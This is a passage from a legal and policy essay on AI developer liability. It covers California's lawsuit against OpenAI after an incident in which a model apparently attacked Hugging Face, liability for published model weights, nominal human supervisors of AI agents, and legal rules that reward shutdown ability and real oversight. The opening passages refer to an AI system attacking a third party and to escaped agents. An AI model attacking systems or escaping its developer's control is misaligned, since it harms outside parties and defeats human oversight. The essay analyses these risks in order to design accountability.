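*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, penalties and any profits OpenAI made from practices the state considers risky. OpenAI replied that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. At the beginning of December, the case was still at an early stage and the allegations were unproven. We may also learn little about AB 316 from the case, because that law concerns harm "to the plaintiff" and OpenAI could argue that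 it does not apply when the state sues on the public's behalf.

The orders California wants are useful only because OpenAI still runs its own models. A judge can tell OpenAI to improve its test networks or suspend an experiment. If OpenAI had published the model and a copy run by someone else had attacked Hugging Face, an order against OpenAI would not have stopped that copy.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

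A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so a law that imposes duties only on systems under the developer's control stops applying to the published copies. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but only the copies they controlled. That limit made sense because a developer cannot switch off a program on a stranger's computer, but it also meant that publishing a model would have narrowed the shutdown duty. The bill reduced this advantage of publishing by separately requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

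Developers have given other reasons for publishing model weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta released its Llama models partly to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, and that selling access to models was not its business. Public weights also let outside researchers study a model and let users keep their data on their own machines. No developer is known to have said anything like the bZeroX founder's remark about open weights, so it would be unfair to treat publication as an attempt to escape liability, though the incentive could still affect a close decision about whether to publish.

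Suppose a developer finds that its model has a flaw likely to cause $100 million of harm to strangers. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a $2 million repair prevents all of it. Suppose instead that the developer has published the weights and offers a corrected version, but the people who run 40% of the copies ignore it. About $40 million of harm then remains. If the law excuses the developer once the model leaves its control, the developer has no legal reason even to prepare the corrected version. If the developer remains liable, it has to account for the likely $40 million in harm before it publishes, when it can still test for longer or release the model to fewer people.

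Making developers liable for everything strangers do with published weights would go too far. Some people will deliberately remove safeguards or use the model to commit crimes, and the developer may have had no practical way to prevent it. A university group that published a small model could face claims far larger than its budget. A fairer rule, close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's bill, would make developers liable for harm they should have expected from publication, taking into account how capable the model was and what copies were already available elsewhere.

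### The supervisor who takes the blame

A company can also keep a person in charge who has little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. The person takes the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish discusses the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions they had rarely practised for.

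In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her inattention was the probable cause but also criticised Uber's inadequate procedures for keeping its drivers attentive. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact without identifying her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

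Blaming Vasquez did not free Uber from civil liability, because an employer usually has to pay for harm caused by its employees' carelessness. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A nominal supervisor protects the developer better when the supervisor is the customer or works for someone else.

Tesla tells drivers who use its Autopilot system to stay attentive. In 2025 a Florida jury considered a crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for his dropped phone and killed a woman standing by the road. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal. The driver had been careless, and he had his foot on the accelerator. But the division of fault shows how much a maker's share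 of liability can fall when the customer is responsible for supervising the system.

For AI agents, the supervisor may be an office worker who approves the agent's actions. If she has to check 400 actions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough for a routine payment but not for a change to a company's network. If she approves a harmful action, the developer can cite her approval, and AB 316 lets it argue that she or her employer was at fault. The developer then has a reason to keep the approval step even if nobody has time to review the actions properly, and less reason to build limits that would stop the agent without her intervention.

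The Illinois bill created nearly the opposite incentive, since part of its shield applied only where no human had meaningfully intervened. A sensible rule would not favor a developer for having a supervisor in name only or for having no supervisor at all.

### Rules that do not punish control

The Dutch court's answer to Pertsev could serve as a general rule. A developer that releases a system without a workable way to stop or correct it would be liable for harm that such control would probably have prevented. A court would judge the decision to release the system, so losing control afterwards would not be an excuse. If a shutdown mechanism would have cost $5 million and reduced expected harm by $50 million, leaving it out was careless, and the developer should not benefit from being unable to control the system.

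The rule should apply to those who designed the system or chose to release it. If it also covered everyone who might have influenced them, lenders and computing companies could respond as the banks did after *Fleet Factors*. Both would need something like the 1996 list of safe activities, so that they would not become liable just for inspecting a developer's controls or cutting off an escaped agent.

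The law of evidence already contains a protection of this kind. If a hotel repairs a broken step after a guest falls, American federal courts generally do not let the guest use the repair to prove that the hotel was negligent. Otherwise, the hotel might leave the step broken until the trial was over. An AI developer that adds monitoring after an accident needs the same assurance. But California's version of the rule does not cover strict product liability. The state's Supreme Court reasoned in 1974 that a mass manufacturer would be unlikely to forgo an improvement, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to avoid creating evidence against itself. That is probably right for a large developer whose agent keeps causing accidents, but less certain for a small one facing a single ruinous claim.

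Some duties remain with a person even after she hires someone else to carry them out. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a woman's brakes failed about three months after a mechanic had overhauled them badly. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but the California Supreme Court held her liable for the crash because an owner cannot delegate the duty to keep her brakes in working order. A similar duty would keep a developer responsible for an agent's shutdown system after it handed the agent to a contractor, an organisation of token holders or a customer's employee. The developer could still recover money from a contractor who did the job badly.

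Strict liability for especially dangerous systems would make control less important in deciding liability, since the developer would pay for an accident whether or not it could have stopped the system. The developer would then value control only as a way to have fewer accidents, which is the incentive the law is meant to create. But this works only if the developer can pay. Before releasing a system it could not recall, a developer might therefore have to buy insurance or post a bond, as Texas drillers do for wells they may later abandon.

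All these rules require a way to tell real control from apparent control. An inspector could order an unannounced shutdown and time how long every copy took to stop. The employer of the office worker who approves 400 actions a day could test her by adding 20 actions that she ought to reject but that would do no harm if approved. If she approved 15 of them, a court should give little weight to the fact that a human was in charge.
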